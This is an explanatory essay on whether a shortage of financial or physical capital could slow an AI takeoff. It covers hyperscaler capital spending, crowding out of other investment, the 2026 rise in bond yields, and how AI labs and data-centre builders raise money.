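# Could a shortage of capital slow an AI takeoff?

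## How could a shortage of capital slow an AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research and other work to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree widely about how long it would last. A ten-year takeoff would give governments and companies time to notice and correct mistakes, which a takeoff of a few months might not. Much of the debate is about software, especially how quickly AI systems could design better ones. But developers also need compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models, which comes from specialised chips in large buildings that need a lot of electricity. Companies have to pay for all of this before they can build a more capable model. If they cannot raise the money, or cannot buy chips and power fast enough, the takeoff could take longer than it would if software were the only limit.

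### Capabilities and economic growth

People measure takeoff speed by what AI systems can do or by how fast the economy grows. Under one common definition based on growth, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented.

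Economic growth is an unreliable sign of AI capabilities, however, because it may lag far behind them. To speed up the whole economy, firms must design new products and robots, test them, build factories and win customers from established competitors. Other effects of the same technology might require much less. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could afford it, so power could shift, perhaps irreversibly, while GDP statistics look normal. As a loose historical parallel, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output began its steep climb only around 1850. A takeoff in capabilities can therefore come before a takeoff in growth, but it need not. Modestly capable systems might instead spread through the economy for years before any system became powerful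 enough to threaten anyone.

So far there are signs of a delay between gains in AI capabilities and gains in productivity. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that a general-purpose technology usually becomes better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and then productivity gains show up in national figures. They measure AI capabilities by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon has been doubling every several months, but labour productivity has followed much the same trends in sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI.

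If AI capabilities advance well before output grows, companies have to pay for the takeoff from the savings of an economy of ordinary size, whereas there is more income to invest if growth comes first.

### How money becomes capability

The process runs in a loop. A developer releases a useful model, and investors raise their estimate of the revenue that it and its successors will earn. Companies raise money based on that estimate and spend it on chips and data centres, which supply more compute. Some of the compute serves customers, and the rest, known as R&D compute, goes into experiments, training and automated research. That work produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

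The company that trains an AI model often doesn't build the data centre. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, buy much of their computing capacity from cloud companies. The largest of these companies, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Most counts also include Meta, which builds on the same scale for its own use. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

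Until 2025 these four companies could cover their capex from the cash their businesses generated. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that in 2026 the combined capex of the four and Oracle will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. The gap is $93 billion on the companies' own forecasts, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). The loop therefore depends increasingly on outside lenders and investors, and on the cost of capital, which is the yearly return they require. When that return rises, some data centres are no longer worth building.

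Even when AI firms can raise money, high equipment prices can limit how much compute it buys. A factory for the most advanced chips, called a fab, costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on expertise that newcomers find hard to copy, so high prices do not quickly bring in new suppliers. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), report that AI firms have raised their investment far more than chip producers have, and that this mismatch has pushed up the price of AI equipment.

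Politics can also interfere, mainly with data centre buildings and their power supply. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, economists and investors told CBS News that they expected the Democrats' victories to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but expected work to continue on sites that already had permits (*Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*).

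These obstacles would leave existing chips running. A funding squeeze slows the growth of compute only after the lead time, which is the time from deciding to build something to using it. A six-month takeoff in capabilities would run almost entirely on compute that companies had already paid for, so a shortage of capital could barely slow it, whereas a five-year takeoff would need several rounds of investment. Developers can also respond to a shortage by moving chips from customers to research, although they then give up revenue on which their next round of funding may depend. They can also look for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. If progress in algorithms alone could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software-only intelligence explosion, which would no longer depend on raising capital.

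### Financial and physical capital

"Capital" can mean money available for investment (financial capital) or the equipment and buildings it pays for (physical capital). A company can have plenty of financial capital and still lack physical capital. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing 200 megawatts would cost about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre itself and $0.4 billion (about 5%) for power infrastructure. The campus would house about 1,170 racks of chips and use as much electricity as 170,000 average US households. Its owner could have the full $8.2 billion and still wait years for a grid connection, and without power, the rest of the investment produces nothing.

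In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Someone who saw only the lower figure might have concluded that Microsoft was short of money.

### The size of the boom

Fitzgerald's tally of the four hyperscalers gives the most recent spending. The BIS bulletin of July 2026 gives a narrow estimate of AI's share of the US economy, and *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a broader one from TS Lombard, a research firm.

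| Measure | Latest figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex, third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion, up 84% in a year | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, worldwide | Fitzgerald |
| Hyperscaler capex, 2026 forecast | $720–740 billion | The same four companies | Fitzgerald |
| AI investment as a share of US GDP, narrow | 0.8% | Data centres with their equipment, and factories for IT hardware | Aldasoro and colleagues, July 2026 |
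| AI investment as a share of US GDP, wide | About 2% in 2026 | AI and data-centre infrastructure | Roeloffs |
| Revenue of the AI labs | No published accounts as of January 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Carpinelli and colleagues |

The gap in the last row matters because expected revenue drives the loop. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when Carpinelli and colleagues wrote, and Google and Meta do not report their AI research units' revenue separately. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics told CBS News that if capex continued at this level, the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s. He thought they were very unlikely to earn that much.

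AI spending up to 2025 was within the range of earlier investment booms. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, put it at around 1% of US GDP, about the size of the shale boom of the mid-2010s and half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com years. Planned spending is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that data centres with a capacity of 183 gigawatts will be complete in the United States by 2032. Together with work on later projects, they would take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.2% for railways between 1870 and 1890. If capital runs short, it is more likely to happen as spending rises towards that level than at present levels.

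### Why the totals differ

Some of the disagreement comes from which countries and companies are counted. The hyperscalers' capex figure covers four firms worldwide, and adding Oracle brings it above $800 billion for 2026. TS Lombard's estimate is also $800 billion, but it covers the whole world, with more than 80% of the spending in the United States. CommBank's *AI investment surge set to lift global economic growth and reshape trade* (2026) gives a global total of around $1 trillion, or about 1% of world GDP. Capex is also an imperfect measure of AI spending. Soto and colleagues point out that it includes projects unrelated to AI and omits data centres that the companies lease from others, so it can be too high or too low.

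Estimates of AI's share of US GDP usually start from official statistics, which have no separate line for AI. The Census Bureau records the cost of building data centres but not the cost of the machines inside, so Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees assume that the equipment costs three times as much as the building. For the campus Van Nieuwerburgh examines, the ratio is closer to two and a half, which would lower the total by about a tenth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts spending on computers above its earlier trend, then adds construction and an estimate for networking equipment. The result depends far more on which spending the analyst counts than on these differences in method. The January BIS paper puts data centres and IT factories at 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, and all IT investment, including software, at 5%.

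Much of what US companies spend on AI also doesn't add directly to US economic growth, because it goes to imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when a US company buys a $4 million rack of chips from Asia, statisticians add $4 million to investment and subtract $4 million for imports, and GDP stays the same. About 90% of US high-technology equipment comes from abroad, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026). That is consistent with CommBank's estimate that 58% of US AI capital spending flows through other economies, because equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data center campus, and 90% of two-thirds is 60%.

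The effect of AI spending on growth varies from quarter to quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, it added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised US growth of 2.1%, after subtracting 0.45 points for imported computers and parts, according to Federal Reserve estimates in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI capex and AI imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. The figure before subtracting imports is the relevant one for financing, because a company needs as much money to buy a foreign server rack as a domestic one.

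### Two opposed hypotheses

One hypothesis is that scarce capital will slow the takeoff in capabilities, because each advance needs a larger investment than the last, while savings, chip factories and electricity grids grow slowly. As AI companies expand, they raise the cost of capital, labour and materials. Other sectors may then invest less, which economists call crowding out. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, believes this has begun. Eventually, AI companies would be unable to borrow enough to build the next data centre.

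The rival hypothesis is that high returns will attract whatever capital the takeoff needs. A model that could do the work of a skilled engineer would be worth so much that lenders would compete to fund its successor and suppliers would expand to equip it. Financiers have already been somewhat inventive, paying for data centres through leases, joint ventures and special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up for one deal that borrow, own the asset and repay the debt from its lease income.

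Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the largest technology companies' spending to estimate the boom those companies expect. The spending is a clue because the companies would risk bankruptcy if their expected profits did not grow in step with it. In their model, the expected boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This estimate reflects what the companies believe, while Brown's doubt about $2 trillion of revenue concerns whether they are right.

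Investment could fall because companies had built enough, because they expected less profit, or because financing had tightened, and only the last would be a shortage of financial capital. The clearest sign of such a shortage would be companies that had customers waiting and sites ready but could not borrow at an interest rate their projects could support. Even if companies could borrow all they wanted, delays in getting chips, grid connections and permits could still slow the takeoff.

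## Is AI investment taking capital away from other sectors?

AI investment is probably displacing some other investment in the United States, but economists disagree about whether the amount is trivial or very large. At first, this crowding out would slow other sectors more than AI, because AI companies are outbidding them for capital. It could still slow a takeoff if AI needs some of the investments it displaces.

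### Where the money can come from

A country pays for its investment with its own saving and with money from abroad:

investment = domestic saving + net inflow from abroad

Investment here means spending on physical capital, including software. Domestic saving is the income that households, companies and the government do not consume, so government borrowing to cover everyday spending reduces domestic saving. The equation is an identity, meaning it is true by definition. It doesn't determine who will cut back, but if companies raise AI investment by 1% of US GDP, or about $320 billion, then Americans have to save more, foreigners have to send more money, or other investment has to fall.

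Saving can rise without anyone consuming less if the economy has idle workers and factories. New spending then raises output and income, and people save part of the extra income. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, the economist Paul Krugman points out that government borrowing in a depressed economy often encourages private investment for this reason. He sees much less slack in the US economy of 2026, which has fairly low unemployment and high inflation.

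During the technology boom of the 1990s, US investment rose both in technology and in other sectors, and Krugman attributes most of this to large inflows of capital from abroad. He finds no similar surge in inflows in recent data. The United States imports most of its AI hardware, but these purchases raise the net inflow only if foreigners put the dollars they receive into American assets, such as bonds or shares. If they spend the dollars on American exports, or if Americans import less of something else, the net inflow stays the same.

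The boom may also be reducing domestic saving, because shareholders feel richer and spend more when share prices rise. Economists at the Minneapolis Federal Reserve estimate that the AI boom adds 0.5–1% of GDP to consumption each year, according to Mint's *The countries most threatened by turbulent bond markets*. They assume three cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of share wealth. If the economy has no spare capacity, this extra consumption leaves roughly $160–320 billion less each year for investment of any kind.

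### How AI spending displaces other spending

The most familiar way AI investment can take capital away from other sectors is by raising interest rates. A company that borrows pays the yield on government bonds plus a spread, the extra yield lenders want for taking on more risk. Heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise government bond yields, because investors who buy AI bonds have less money left for government ones. It can also raise spreads, because investors become reluctant to hold more corporate debt. Either way, a new warehouse for a company unrelated to AI may no longer earn enough to cover the interest.

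AI companies also compete for labour and materials. A contractor who earns more from data centres may hire electricians away from an apartment block, and the developer of the apartments then has to pay more or wait. Similarly, AI demand has raised the price of memory chips for makers of cars and personal computers.

Companies can also fund AI by moving money within their own budgets, which need not affect any market price. An IT department might pay for AI tools by cancelling other software. The hyperscalers have paid for much of their AI investment by buying back fewer shares, according to an account of Goldman Sachs research in 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026). They don't have to cancel other projects to do this, but shareholders would have reinvested some of the buyback cash in other companies, which now have to find the money elsewhere. Measuring crowding out by counting AI bonds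 would miss these effects.

### Why houses give way before chips

When interest rates rise, the cost of owning long-lived assets goes up the most. Economists measure this with the user cost, which is what it costs to hold an asset for a year:

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation)

Depreciation is the share of its value an asset loses in a year. Interest is what the owner pays on borrowed money or could have earned on their own. If the interest rate rises from 6% to 8%, the yearly cost of holding a chip that loses 20% of its value a year rises from 26% of its price (20% depreciation plus 6% interest) to 28%, an increase of about 8%. For a house that loses 2% a year, the cost rises from 8% of its price to 10%, an increase of 25%.

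| Asset worth $1 million | Yearly depreciation (illustrative) | Yearly cost at 6% interest | Yearly cost at 8% interest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 20% | $260,000 | $280,000 | 8% |
| Power lines | 3% | $90,000 | $110,000 | 22% |
| Houses | 2% | $80,000 | $100,000 | 25% |

An AI campus contains both short-lived and long-lived assets. Computing equipment makes up $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion campus described earlier. If the equipment loses 20% of its value a year and everything else loses 3%, the same rise in interest rates increases the yearly cost of the campus by 10%, from about $1.69 billion to $1.85 billion.

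This formula leaves out taxes and expected price changes. Including price changes would make the contrast sharper. Someone who expects house prices to rise by 3% a year can subtract that gain from the cost of owning a house, so an increase in the cost from 8% of the price to 10% becomes an increase from 5% to 7%, or 40%. Chip owners can't expect such a gain, because better chips keep reducing the value of old ones.

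Krugman thinks this is one of the main reasons why AI spending has withstood high interest rates. It also limits how much investment in other sectors we should expect high rates to crowd out. Economists have struggled to find any effect of interest rates on business investment, as Krugman wrote in an earlier post, *Warning*. Higher rates should therefore reduce investment most in housing and other long-lived construction, and relatively little in ordinary business equipment.

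### Goldman Sachs's estimate

The most detailed estimate of crowding out comes from Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, economists at Goldman Sachs. In August 2026 they expected US AI investment to reach nearly $600 billion that year. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) measures this investment by adding up capex by the hyperscalers and other AI companies, subtracting what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, and leaving out projects in other countries. The result was $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, and two other methods gave similar totals.

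Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* reports that Rindels and Mericle found AI borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, perhaps reducing non-AI investment by $10 billion. But that estimate covers only the effect of interest rates. A fuller account in Chinese, 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026), gives a total of about $50 billion from three channels.

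| What AI displaces | Estimated loss in 2026 | How Goldman calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Other technology spending | About $30 billion | Assumes that AI gradually replaces a quarter of the hyperscalers' 2022 capex (about $20 billion in the past year), and that a fifth of a $60 billion rise in spending on AI services displaces other output |
| Other construction | Just over $10 billion | Assumes that a quarter of a $45 billion rise in AI construction displaced other projects |
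| Investment by other borrowers | About $10 billion | Uses a model of how much AI bond sales raised interest rates |

Most of this total depends on fractions that Goldman assumed. If AI had displaced half of the hyperscalers' earlier capex and half of the new construction, instead of a quarter, the loss would be about $80 billion, still only 0.25% of GDP.

Goldman had some evidence that AI spending displaced little other investment. In a survey of companies that buy AI services, 89% spent between 1% and 5% of their IT budgets on them. The companies covered about two-thirds of the cost by cutting other spending, but most of those cuts were to services that GDP statistics count as business expenses rather than investment.

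Displacement is easiest to see in construction, though mainly in certain places. Data centres make up 9% of private non-residential construction nationally, but half or more in a few states. Gross margins on data centres are more than twice those on non-technology projects, which gives contractors a strong reason to move workers and materials to them. Nationally, however, Rindels and Mericle found almost no tendency for other construction to fall when AI construction rose. Construction wages had grown only one percentage point faster than wages overall, though electricians' wages had risen more.

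Goldman attributes the limited displacement so far partly to timing. Factory building was falling as subsidies from the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act ran down, and home building was weak, so workers and materials were available for data centres. Goldman expects much more displacement in a year or two if data-centre spending grows as forecast, because factory building will by then have stopped falling. Weak home building may also be partly a result of crowding out. High mortgage rates discourage people from buying new homes, and if AI borrowing has raised those rates, some of the spare capacity in construction exists because AI had already displaced housing.

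Axios also reported that AI accounts for 10% of business fixed investment and 15% of equipment investment, but the two shares can't both describe the same $600 billion. They would imply totals of $6 trillion for business fixed investment and $4 trillion for equipment. Those totals would be 19% and 12% of the $32.38 trillion GDP projection in Xataka's *Goldman Sachs ha hecho las cuentas del boom de la IA*, while the usual shares are nearer 14% and 5%.

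中金在线 reports that AI's share of business investment had been above 10% in recent quarters, which helps to explain the first number, since 10% was a minimum. If business investment is 14% of GDP, $600 billion would be about 13% of business investment. The 15% probably comes from a narrower count of AI equipment, since official statistics treat some AI hardware as a component of other products and don't count it as investment.

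### Has other investment fallen?

In October, Tiffany Wilding, an economist at the bond manager Pimco, published a chart that seems to support a larger effect. AI-related investment had grown as a share of GDP while other private fixed investment had declined. Business Today quotes her as calling this "a pattern consistent with crowding out". She thought higher interest rates and wider spreads for riskier borrowers had probably contributed. Krugman made a similar chart comparing changes in business investment in software and information processing since the start of 2023 with changes in all other investment, and concluded that the crowding out was dramatic.

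The timing suggests that AI borrowing did not cause most of this decline. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds the same pattern in the three years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Data-centre investment tripled and technology investment as a whole grew by half, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because spending elsewhere fell. Those three years ended before interest rates rose sharply in 2026, and for most of that time the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of their own cash flow.

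Other causes could account for much of the fall. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023 to fight inflation, and the increases hurt housing before AI companies were borrowing much. Factory building declined with the subsidies that had caused it to boom. Tariffs also discouraged investment. Goldman estimates that they cut capex growth by about 1.5 percentage points in 2025 and expects them to cut it by 0.7 points in 2026, according to *The AI spending boom just got bigger*.

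A falling share of GDP can also make non-AI investment look weaker than it is. If non-AI investment grows by 2% in a year when GDP in current dollars grows by 5%, its share falls even though companies are spending more on it.

Comparing places with many data centres to places with few is more informative. Goldman compared states' construction wages this way and found no clear difference. That is good evidence against a severe shortage of construction workers, but it can't rule out an effect through interest rates, because that would affect every state at once.

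### Borrowers who ignore the price

Companies normally sell fewer bonds when yields rise, so investors have less new debt to absorb. Bloomberg journalist Tasos Vossos reports in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that this pattern held for a decade up to 2025 and then reversed. By early October 2026, companies had sold $1.69 trillion of US corporate bonds, about 30% more than a year earlier, even though average yields had risen about 1.2 percentage points to 5.97%.

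AI companies kept borrowing because they hoped for enormous profits. Strategists at the hedge fund Sona estimated that if spreads rose by another 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, hyperscalers would mostly switch to shorter loans rather than borrow less. Other companies were more cautious. In the week of Vossos's report, US companies sold $11.4 billion of bonds, less than half what dealers had expected. A banker at MUFG said that "sticker shock" was holding up several of his deals.

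This is stronger evidence than the investment charts because it involves companies that wanted to borrow but held back when they saw the cost. It doesn't show how much AI contributed to that cost. Vossos also mentions heavier government borrowing and fear of inflation from the standoff between the United States and Iran. If those alone had raised yields, hyperscalers might have kept borrowing anyway, and bond sales and yields would still have risen together. Some of the delayed deals may also have gone ahead later.

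However, spreads show little sign that AI is taking capital away from other sectors, at least for safe borrowers. In August, spreads for companies outside AI were close to record lows. More recent figures in Realtid's *Investerare har börjat kräva rabatt på AI-obligationer*, which cites Reuters, put the spread at about 115 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for AI issuers and 78 for all investment-grade companies (those with good credit ratings). Since the 78 includes AI issuers, other investment-grade companies must average slightly less.

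Investors who already hold a lot of AI debt seem to be looking for something else to buy. When the insurance broker Aon raised money for a $13.5 billion acquisition, investors placed orders for about $65 billion, which helped push down the yield on its 30-year bonds. AI borrowing may therefore have lowered Aon's spread.

Lenders were less selective at the start of the year. Aldasoro and colleagues found in January that AI borrowers paid a spread of 6.2 percentage points in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies, while other borrowers paid 6.1. This is only a rough comparison, because private credit is a different market from investment-grade bonds. Since October, lenders have also charged much more for the riskiest AI projects.

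So far, investors have mostly raised spreads for AI companies and, as Wilding noted, for weaker companies in general. If AI is raising borrowing costs for strong companies in other sectors, it must be doing so through government bond yields, which affect all borrowers.

### Why interest rates rose in 2026

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 4.6% in mid-July to a peak of 5.36% in the autumn, according to Bloomberg's *Big Banks See Treasury Rebound in 2027 as Fed Concludes Hikes* (2026). By 3 December it had fallen to 5.06%, while the 30-year yield was 5.40%, according to More's *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (2026). The rise in yields has made mortgages more expensive. Krugman calculates in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* that the rate on a standard mortgage went from about 6% before the Iran war to almost 7.3% in early October, which adds $431 to the monthly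 payment on a $500,000 loan.

Oil prices and the Federal Reserve explain part of this. The war pushed up the price of oil, and on 16 September the Fed raised its main interest rate for the first time since 2023, to 3.75–4% (Rubinstein, Ditta and Ficurilli, *3 Issues Affecting Financing Negotiations Amid Market Shift*, 2026). Investors expected another increase on 9 December. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, had risen from 3.1% to 3.3% since late summer (*Fed-Zinserhöhung am 9. Dezember*, 2026). Bond yields fell on 3 December as oil fell below $95 a barrel.

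Fed chair Kevin Warsh has stopped giving markets advance guidance about interest rates, which may have added to the rise in market rates. Campbell reports in *Warsh welcomes yield spikes as 'change for the better'* (2026) that Warsh acknowledged this possibility in July.

Expected inflation seems to have played little part. The Cato Institute's *Persistently Higher Treasury Yields Could Add Trillions to the Debt* notes that essentially all of September's increase was in real yields, which are what investors earn after expected inflation. This is consistent with AI companies competing for a limited supply of money, but also with investors expecting the Fed to raise interest rates and keep inflation under control, which would raise real yields too.

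Governments also borrow far more than AI companies do. The Congressional Budget Office expects a US federal deficit of $2.1 trillion for 2026. Goldman's forecasts, as reported by Realtid, imply that the large cloud and technology companies will borrow about $260 billion, or an eighth as much. Deficits were already large before 2026, so they don't easily explain a sudden rise in yields, but investors may have become more worried about them. Yields rose in many rich countries, and the stress was worst in those with weak public finances, especially France. AI companies could raise yields worldwide by drawing money out of other countries, but this wouldn't explain why France suffered more than Switzerland.

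In late September, Krugman wrote in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026) that he still had some doubts, but his best guess was that the AI boom was the main cause of the rise in bond yields. He thought inflation from the Iran war had added to its effect. A week later, he argued that neither fear of a US default nor fear of runaway inflation fitted the evidence. He also thought that some investors were selling bonds to pay off their own debts, which pushed yields even higher.

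AI can raise yields even before companies borrow. A Reuters columnist argues that investors expect AI to bring a long-term surge in productivity, and that this expectation has raised estimates of the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. People who expect to be richer in future have less reason to save now, and companies have more reason to invest. A model based only on AI bond sales would leave out this effect.

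The next year should help show which of these explanations is right. Goldman expects annualised spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. It also expects the ten-year yield to fall back to 4.6%, so it evidently doesn't think AI borrowing is why yields have stayed high. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley expect a yield of about 5%. If yields stay above 5% after oil prices have fallen and the Fed has stopped raising rates, Krugman's explanation will be much more plausible.

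### Does the August estimate still hold?

The rise in yields since August mainly affects one part of Goldman's estimate, the $10 billion of investment lost to higher borrowing costs. Goldman linked that loss to an increase of five basis points, so each basis point reduced other companies' investment by about $2 billion. Corporate bond yields rose by about 120 basis points from the start of the year to early October. At the same ratio, the loss would be $60 billion if AI caused a quarter of that increase and $240 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, if AI caused all of it. These figures are rough because companies may respond differently to a large increase and usually take time to change their plans.

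Goldman's estimate of five basis points also left out some of the ways AI affects interest rates, because it covered only the effect of AI bond sales. In Ma's *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect* (2025), Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research said that AI spending lifts share prices, which leads to more investment and keeps interest rates high. Goldman counted the extra consumer spending from higher share prices in its estimate of AI's effect on GDP, but not in its estimate for borrowing costs.

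I think Goldman's $50 billion is a reasonable estimate of the loss up to the summer, but probably too low for the end of the year.

If AI caused a quarter of the rise in yields, the total would be about $100 billion, or a sixth of US AI investment. The evidence doesn't fully support Krugman's claim that AI is crowding out everything else, because much of the decline in other investment came before yields rose and has other plausible causes.

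### Housing, factories, the grid and start-ups

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares the AI boom to Dutch disease, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*. The name comes from the Netherlands, where a boom in natural gas exports raised the value of the currency and made Dutch factories less competitive. Slok says AI is drawing capital, electricity and workers away from the rest of the economy. When the Fed raises interest rates to cool the economy, sales of houses and cars fall while the hyperscalers keep spending. Rates may then have to stay high for longer, which hurts the weaker sectors further.

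The speed of the boom makes it harder for other sectors to adjust. Slok calculates that AI investment is growing by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year, compared with roughly 0.5 points at the peak of the housing boom and 0.15 for telecoms. Training electricians and building power stations takes years, so a boom this fast has to take more electricians and power from existing uses.

Housing is the sector most likely to suffer, because it depends on long-term borrowing and uses some of the same workers as data centres. Dutta raised this concern in August 2025, noting that the United States already had too few homes. Mortgage rates were already high and the market for new homes had cooled, as Ma notes, so AI could at most have worsened an existing problem. Long-term borrowing also makes offices and other commercial buildings sensitive to interest rates, and Krugman cites a *Wall Street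 Journal* report that higher rates were causing property deals to collapse.

Manufacturers compete with data centres for construction workers, electricity and loans, and Krugman argues that the tax code favours data centres by subsidising them. Data centres also increase the demand for new power lines, but higher interest rates make power lines more expensive to own, by 22% in the example above. Utilities can pass this cost on to customers, and Dutta found that household bills were already rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast.

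Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for shares, also provides some evidence. AI accounted for 65.4% of the value of US venture capital deals in 2025, according to the economist Dambisa Moyo in *¿Está la IA desplazando a otras inversiones?*. She worries that biotechnology and nanotechnology will get too little funding, and cites a 2024 warning that green technology start-ups were finding it much harder to raise money.

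AI can take a large share of start-up funding without other start-ups receiving less. Suppose AI start-ups and all others each raise $100 billion one year, and the next year AI start-ups raise $190 billion while the others still raise $100 billion. AI's share rises from 50% to about 65%. To show crowding out, one would need to find, for example, that promising biotechnology companies were raising less than before and that their investors had moved the money to AI.

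If these sectors lose out, a takeoff in economic growth would slow more than a takeoff in capabilities. A developer can still train a better model when Americans build fewer houses and factories, but growth in output depends on many of the investments that high interest rates delay. The grid matters for both kinds of takeoff, because new data centres need power lines too. AI companies could delay those lines by helping to push up interest rates.

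## Can AI companies raise enough money?

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI companies could still raise enormous sums, although they paid more interest than in the spring. Some of the smaller companies that build and run data centres for them could no longer raise that much. This matters for a takeoff because the developers of the best models have ordered part of their future compute from those suppliers.

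### Where the money comes from

A company that can pay for data centres out of its operating cash flow doesn't need to borrow. But even the hyperscalers now also need outside money, and the AI labs have much less cash flow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

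Selling shares brings in money that a company never has to repay, but its existing owners give up part of the future profits. Anthropic (2026) received $91.6 billion, before fees, from its initial public offering (IPO) in November. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the IPO was the largest in history, even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion a month later. The shares still sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Share offerings by three weaker companies that build AI infrastructure, Elice, Firmus Grid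 and Nscale, ran into trouble that autumn, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*.

Corporate bonds have supplied more money than any other kind of borrowing. The five largest hyperscalers sold about $121 billion of them in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024 (Mondaq, *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026). Hyperscalers sold $279 billion in 2026 through early December, according to a Reuters analysis published by CNA. This funding runs out when investors decide they own enough debt from the same few companies. The labs have hardly been able to use it. The main buyers of high-grade bonds are insurers and pension funds, and the big rating agencies had not yet published a rating for Anthropic when it filed for its IPO (The Business Times, *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns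 of more debt*, 2026).

Special purpose vehicles (SPVs) borrow to build data centres for tenants. They issued $79 billion of project debt in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Enikos' *Τα γιγαντιαία χρέη της βιομηχανίας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης προκαλούν εκνευρισμό στους επενδυτές*. The tenant can often keep this debt off its balance sheet. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) argues that such structures protect the hyperscalers' credit ratings but add to total borrowing and make the risks harder to see.

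Buyers for project debt were already getting scarcer in August. Bloomberg's Davide Barbuscia described a $3.9 billion bond for a Microsoft-linked facility in Georgia. It had a high-grade rating but yielded about 7.23%, and the underwriters sold some of it to investors who normally buy junk (low-rated) bonds. Junk investors can't make up for the missing buyers for long, because their whole market is worth about $1.5 trillion, less than a fifth of the high-grade market. Rising yields also hurt landlords, many of whom have fixed their rents under long leases and can't pass higher interest on to tenants. Carolyn Campbell of Morgan Stanley told Bloomberg that bonds backed by such rents become much harder to issue as borrowing costs approach 8%. The highest-rated of these bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of the year and nearly 7% by November.

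Private credit funds also buy project debt, so adding the two sources together would count some loans twice. Much of the funds' money belongs to pension funds, insurance companies and university endowments, as Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* points out. Private credit funds are especially important to neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips and depend heavily on borrowed money. Neoclouds issued $57 billion of debt of all kinds in 2026, by Enikos' count. The ten listed neoclouds owed about three times their annual revenue, and only two were profitable.

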